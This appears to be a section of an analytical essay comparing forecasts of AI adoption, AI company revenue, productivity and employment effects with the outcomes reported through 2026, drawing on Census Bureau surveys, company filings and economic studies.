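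## Adoption, revenue and economic effects

Forecasts of AI's real-world impact can predict how many firms will use AI, how much they will pay for it or how much more they will produce. The 2025 survey that underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half gives a reason to doubt that these are a single kind of target, with forecasts that tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Firms' forecasts of their own use

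Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it within six months. The second answer is a forecast that the same survey can check half a year later. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, July 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares expected with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at about the expected rate.

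The table shows four points in the series. The first and last are the paper's own figures, as reported by the news site TechInformed. The other two come from the Census Bureau paper *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) and Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

| When firms answered | Expected within six months | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
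| Third quarter of 2023 | Growth of over a quarter | Growth of 14% | Early |
| February 2024 | About 6.6% of firms | About 5.7% in September 2024 | Early |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% by the end of June | About right |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% | About right |

According to Allen's figures, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was 5.7% in September 2024 (3.9 ÷ 0.68). In February 2024, the share was 5.4%. Firms expected it to rise by 1.2 points, but it had risen by about 0.3 points by September 2024.

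The first row is less certain. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* reports that use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, an increase of 46% instead of 14%. The two papers presumably average different weeks or firms, and expected growth may also have been higher on the Census Bureau's measure.

Firms did foresee one acceleration in AI use. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, noticed that the AI use firms expected began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. Growth in actual use sped up about six months later, at the beginning of 2025.

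The error in the last row is too small to have a reliable direction. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, gives expected use as 22% for nearly the same period, which would make the forecast slightly too high instead of slightly too low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions were within two percentage points on average, but fewer than 10% of firms used AI for most of the period, so a two-point error was at least a fifth of the total. The agency thinks a longer series is needed to confirm that firms are getting better at predicting their own use.

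The form of the question can also produce an error, because firms answer yes or no without giving a probability. If 100 firms each have a 30% chance of using AI in six months, all should answer no, but about 30 will be using it. If each has a 70% chance, all should answer yes, but about 30 won't be using it. A gap between expected and actual use therefore doesn't prove that firms misjudged their chances.

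These forecasts are also quite different from the famous ones. A firm that expects to use AI within six months may already have chosen the product and budgeted for it, so it has fewer remaining steps to overlook than a scientist predicting the future of a profession.

### What counts as using AI

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about firms' use of AI from use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose office manager drafts emails with a chatbot would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Reported use almost doubled, from about 9.6% of firms in September to about 18% at the end of the year. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services.

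A forecast in early 2025 that 12% of firms would be using AI by December would look much too low against the published figure of 18%. But AI use as measured by the old question had been growing by about a third of a percentage point a month. At that rate it would have reached roughly 10.6% in December, so the forecast would probably have been a little too high.

Surveys that count workers instead of firms give much higher figures. In a hypothetical economy with 95 firms of five employees each and five firms of 200 each, if ten of the small firms and all the large ones use AI, 15% of firms use it, but 71% of employees work at a firm that does. American firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. Allen thinks such differences explain most of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the result of a Federal Reserve survey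 of executives, in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census data by employment, the 18% rises only to 32%. The gap between 32% and 78% must have other causes, such as who answers and what they are asked. The executives' survey lists several technologies, including robotics and image processing, and a firm counts as a user if it has any of them.

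Figures for the whole population vary as well. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. A forecast based on either precedent would have predicted adoption too late. The same report puts the United States at 28.3%, in 24th place, while a household survey that Allen cites found that about half of Americans were using generative AI outside work in November 2025. Whether a US forecast of 40% was too high or too low would therefore depend on which figure was used.

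Most of this use is light. In the household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that the executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

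In that survey, 69% of firms used some form of AI, and 75% expected to within three years. That forecast runs to around the end of 2028 but already looks cautious. In Britain, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

### Revenue in 2026

The best figures on AI revenue now come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the amended filing put third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion.

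A forecast of these figures could have been too high or too low, depending on which trend the forecaster extended. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew about 9-fold in 2024 and 12-fold in 2025. Tenfold growth in 2026 would bring in $45.9 billion. The company had $33.2 billion by the end of September, so it needs $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that total, well below its third-quarter revenue. A forecast of tenfold growth will therefore probably be somewhat too low.

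A forecaster who looked only at the latest quarters would have made the opposite error. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, or 2.45-fold. The same growth again would have produced

11.56 × 2.45 = $28.3 billion

in the third quarter, and the actual figure was 40% lower.

Most information about OpenAI comes from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the figure to one person familiar with the matter. But OpenAI's finance chief said in a November interview that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

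In late September, press reports had put the figure at $70 billion. The commentary explains that the difference came from counting the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. A forecast of $60 billion would have seemed too low at the end of September and too high by mid-October, although OpenAI's sales were the same.

OpenAI's own forecasts then proved too high. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and that results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. These projections also became public through unnamed sources. If the shortfall is 20%, the company had expected about 50 ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion. Freedom Bunker mentions two further forecasts that are not yet due. One is annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by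 the end of 2026, which would require a 40% rise in December alone. The other is revenue of $105 billion in 2027, about three times the 2026 total.

Customers can switch between AI companies, so one company's shortfall doesn't show that total spending on AI is lower than expected. OpenAI's share of business spending on its own and a rival's models rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6, then fell to around 35% when GPT-6's successor disappointed customers.

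The two companies' combined revenue has kept growing quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $118 billion. The final figure in the 2025 survey was $30.4 billion for these two companies and xAI. The survey's median respondent had expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to $103 billion in December. That forecast would again be too low, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI and Anthropic have counted revenue differently, as The Straits Times notes.

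Revenue can grow this fast without many new users. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times as much as before. Its revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times the year before's. If both figures cover the same period, existing customers account for 9 ÷ 13, or about 70%, of the revenue. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about three percentage points between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A forecaster could therefore be right about how many firms would use AI and still greatly underestimate how much they would pay for it.

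### Productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ enormously. Yotzov and colleagues cite two of the best known. Acemoglu, whose calculation Erdil reconstructed, expects AI to add 0.66% to American productivity over ten years. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16% (1.015^10 = 1.16). Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) and Goldman's is for labour productivity (output relative to labour alone), but that difference can't explain a gap this large.

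These ten-year forecasts all come due in 2033 or later. The table converts them to yearly rates and compares them with estimates of AI's effects so far. Baslandze and colleagues report the estimates by American finance chiefs and cite Aghion and Bunel's forecast. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* multiplied the growth in hours spent using AI by the time it saves, and called the result "almost certainly too generous".

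| | Period | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | | |
| Acemoglu | Ten years | Less than 0.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from the tasks AI can do | Ten years | 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | Ten years | 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Ten years | 1.5 percentage points |
| **Estimates so far** | | |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Last three years | About 0.1% |
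| The Economist | Last year | 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Finance chiefs, from revenue and employment (Baslandze and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.6% |
| Finance chiefs' own impression (Baslandze and colleagues) | 2025 | 1.8% |

The lowest estimate is close to Acemoglu's forecast and the highest is above Goldman's. The two surveys of executives even overlap in time and country, so much of the difference must come from how the researchers asked and calculated. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee over three years, and 89% of firms reported no effect. Baslandze and colleagues asked about a single year, and calculated the lower of their two figures with the formula

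implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

The finance chiefs expect this revenue-based gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they perceived in 2025. If it does, revenue lagged behind the perceived gain, much as the J-curve implies; otherwise, the finance chiefs will have forecast the effect too early. They also expect a perceived gain of 3.0% in 2026, so next year's survey could find a new gap between the two measures even if the revenue-based gain reaches 1.8%.

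The revenue-based figure could be too high for the economy as a whole. Suppose two law firms compete for the same clients, and one uses AI to win some of the other's. Its finance chief credits AI with the extra revenue, but the rival's finance chief has no reason to report that the rival's own use of AI reduced revenue. The two reports average to a gain, although the firms together serve no more clients than before. This may happen often, since Baslandze and colleagues found that gains were linked most closely to firms' efforts to improve their products and reach customers, and less to cutting costs.

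After subtracting the effect of extra capital, Baslandze and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.5% for 2025, three quarters of what Acemoglu forecasts over ten years. If the whole economy gained that much, his forecast was far too low, but if most of the gain was revenue taken from competitors, one year of data is little evidence either way.

The executives in the four-country survey forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the 0.29% they report for the last three. The forecasts range from 0.9% in Germany and Australia to 2.3% in the United States. They are due around the end of 2028. The averages depend on an assumption about the biggest gains, because executives chose from a list of ranges. Yotzov and colleagues counted any increase above 5% as 7.5% and any smaller one as 2.5%. With 12% of firms expecting a large gain and 25% a small one,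 the positive answers contribute

0.12 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.5%,

and firms that expect a loss bring the average down slightly. If the large gains were really 15%, the average would rise by another 0.9 points.

People spend little of their working time using AI, which helps explain why the effects so far are small. Stanford HAI summarises studies in which AI made customer support staff and software developers 14% to 26% more productive, but helped less or lowered productivity in work that needed more judgment. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. In a 40-hour week that is 4.5% of the time, so a gain of 20% during those hours would raise total output by only 0.9%. As with the bottleneck formula, the small total alone doesn't favour either explanation.

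### Profit and employment

There is less evidence on profit. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit was flat in 2026. A flat share could hide growing effects, because a company whose gain doubles is still counted once. Yotzov and colleagues also warn that McKinsey's survey respondents are paid to answer online, so it is unclear whether they are executives. The companies that sell AI have not reliably made a profit either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss even as its revenue rose.

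Firms have also failed to achieve some of the effects they adopted AI for. Highfill and Samuels looked at industries whose firms had told the Census Bureau why they adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. Productivity later grew relatively fast in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products. In industries where they had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, according to TechInformed. The firms were giving their motives rather than predicting when the effects would arrive, and AI could do much less then than it can now. But an analyst who had treated the plans to automate labour as a prediction of job losses would have expected those losses too soon.

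Executives report that AI has had almost no effect on total employment so far. In the four-country survey, their estimates for the last three years range from a fall of 0.14% in Britain to a rise of 0.32% in Australia. For the next three years, they forecast a fall of 0.7% on average and 1.2% in the United States. American employees, asked the same question, forecast a rise of 0.5%, so at least one group is wrong about the direction. The finance chiefs in the other survey expected AI to reduce American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

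All of these figures are far below the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei said was possible by May 2030. If American executives are right and everyone who loses a job stays unemployed, unemployment will rise by only about one percentage point by late 2028. But executives' expectations are changing quickly. In early 2025 British executives forecast that AI would reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and less than a year later they forecast a 1.4% reduction.

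The total may hide a larger effect on young workers. According to Stanford HAI, the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of payroll records that also found a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but no effect on employment overall. But a study of detailed Danish data found very limited effects on the labour market in 2024, and an American study cited by Baslandze and colleagues found no clear change in the mix of occupations since the release of ChatGPT.

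These findings can all be true. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and hires 100 people a year to replace those who leave. If it shrinks by 1% without dismissing anyone, it hires 90 people instead of 100, so hiring falls by 10%. Beginners bear most of that loss, and it would hardly show in a study of total employment. British executives who expect AI to reduce their workforce think about two thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. But other causes of weak hiring, such as a slump in the software industry, would also affect beginners first, so the fall among young developers does not prove that AI replaced them.

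Forecasts that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026 were clearly too early, while forecasts that it would have no effect on anybody may have underestimated its impact. For forecasts between these extremes, the direction of the error depends on whether they covered all workers or only those starting their careers.

### Where the direction of error changes

The direction of error in forecasts of AI's impact evidently varies by measure and over time. Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were first too high, then too low, then nearly right. Revenue forecasts were too low in 2025, and OpenAI's were too high in late 2026. Most forecasts of productivity and employment are for dates that have not yet arrived.

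This is a problem for the broad form of the target explanation. The narrower version covers only effects that require most firms to change, and it is consistent with the finance chiefs' perception of gains that have not yet appeared in revenue. But it has hardly been tested, because the main forecasts it applies to run until 2028 or later.

The Census data allow a small test of the capability explanation, because they compare forecasts of the same thing, AI use, across different kinds of work. In late 2025, firms nationally forecast their use of AI about right, but those in finance and in professional, scientific and technical services underestimated its growth. This fits the capability explanation if AI is better at the work these firms do. However, professional services include lawyers and architects as well as programmers, and the published data don't separate them. Firms in both industries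 may also have had more money to spend on AI.

Both explanations have more trouble accounting for the errors in forecasts of OpenAI's revenue. The forecasts were of the same quantity as in 2025, and customers were buying much the same kind of help, but the error changed direction within a year. The company's forecasters had seen sales surge after GPT-6 and apparently expected the surge to continue. Forecasts of METR's time horizon also extended a recent trend, so the dates they predicted were too late when progress sped up.

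The disagreement between executives and employees about jobs gives some support to the forecaster explanation. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as improving efficiency, which could raise the gains they report and predict. How the questions are constructed matters at least as much. The Census Bureau's new wording almost doubled the measured use of AI, and a different way of counting partners' sales changed OpenAI's reported revenue by $20 billion. Both changes are larger than most forecasting errors in these data.

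The four-country survey could eventually separate some of these causes. The executives surveyed forecast use, productivity and employment at the same time and in the same format, and the researchers plan to repeat the questions twice a year. If the same executives underestimated their use of AI and overestimated its effect on productivity, neither their general optimism nor the choice of forecaster could explain why the errors went in opposite directions.
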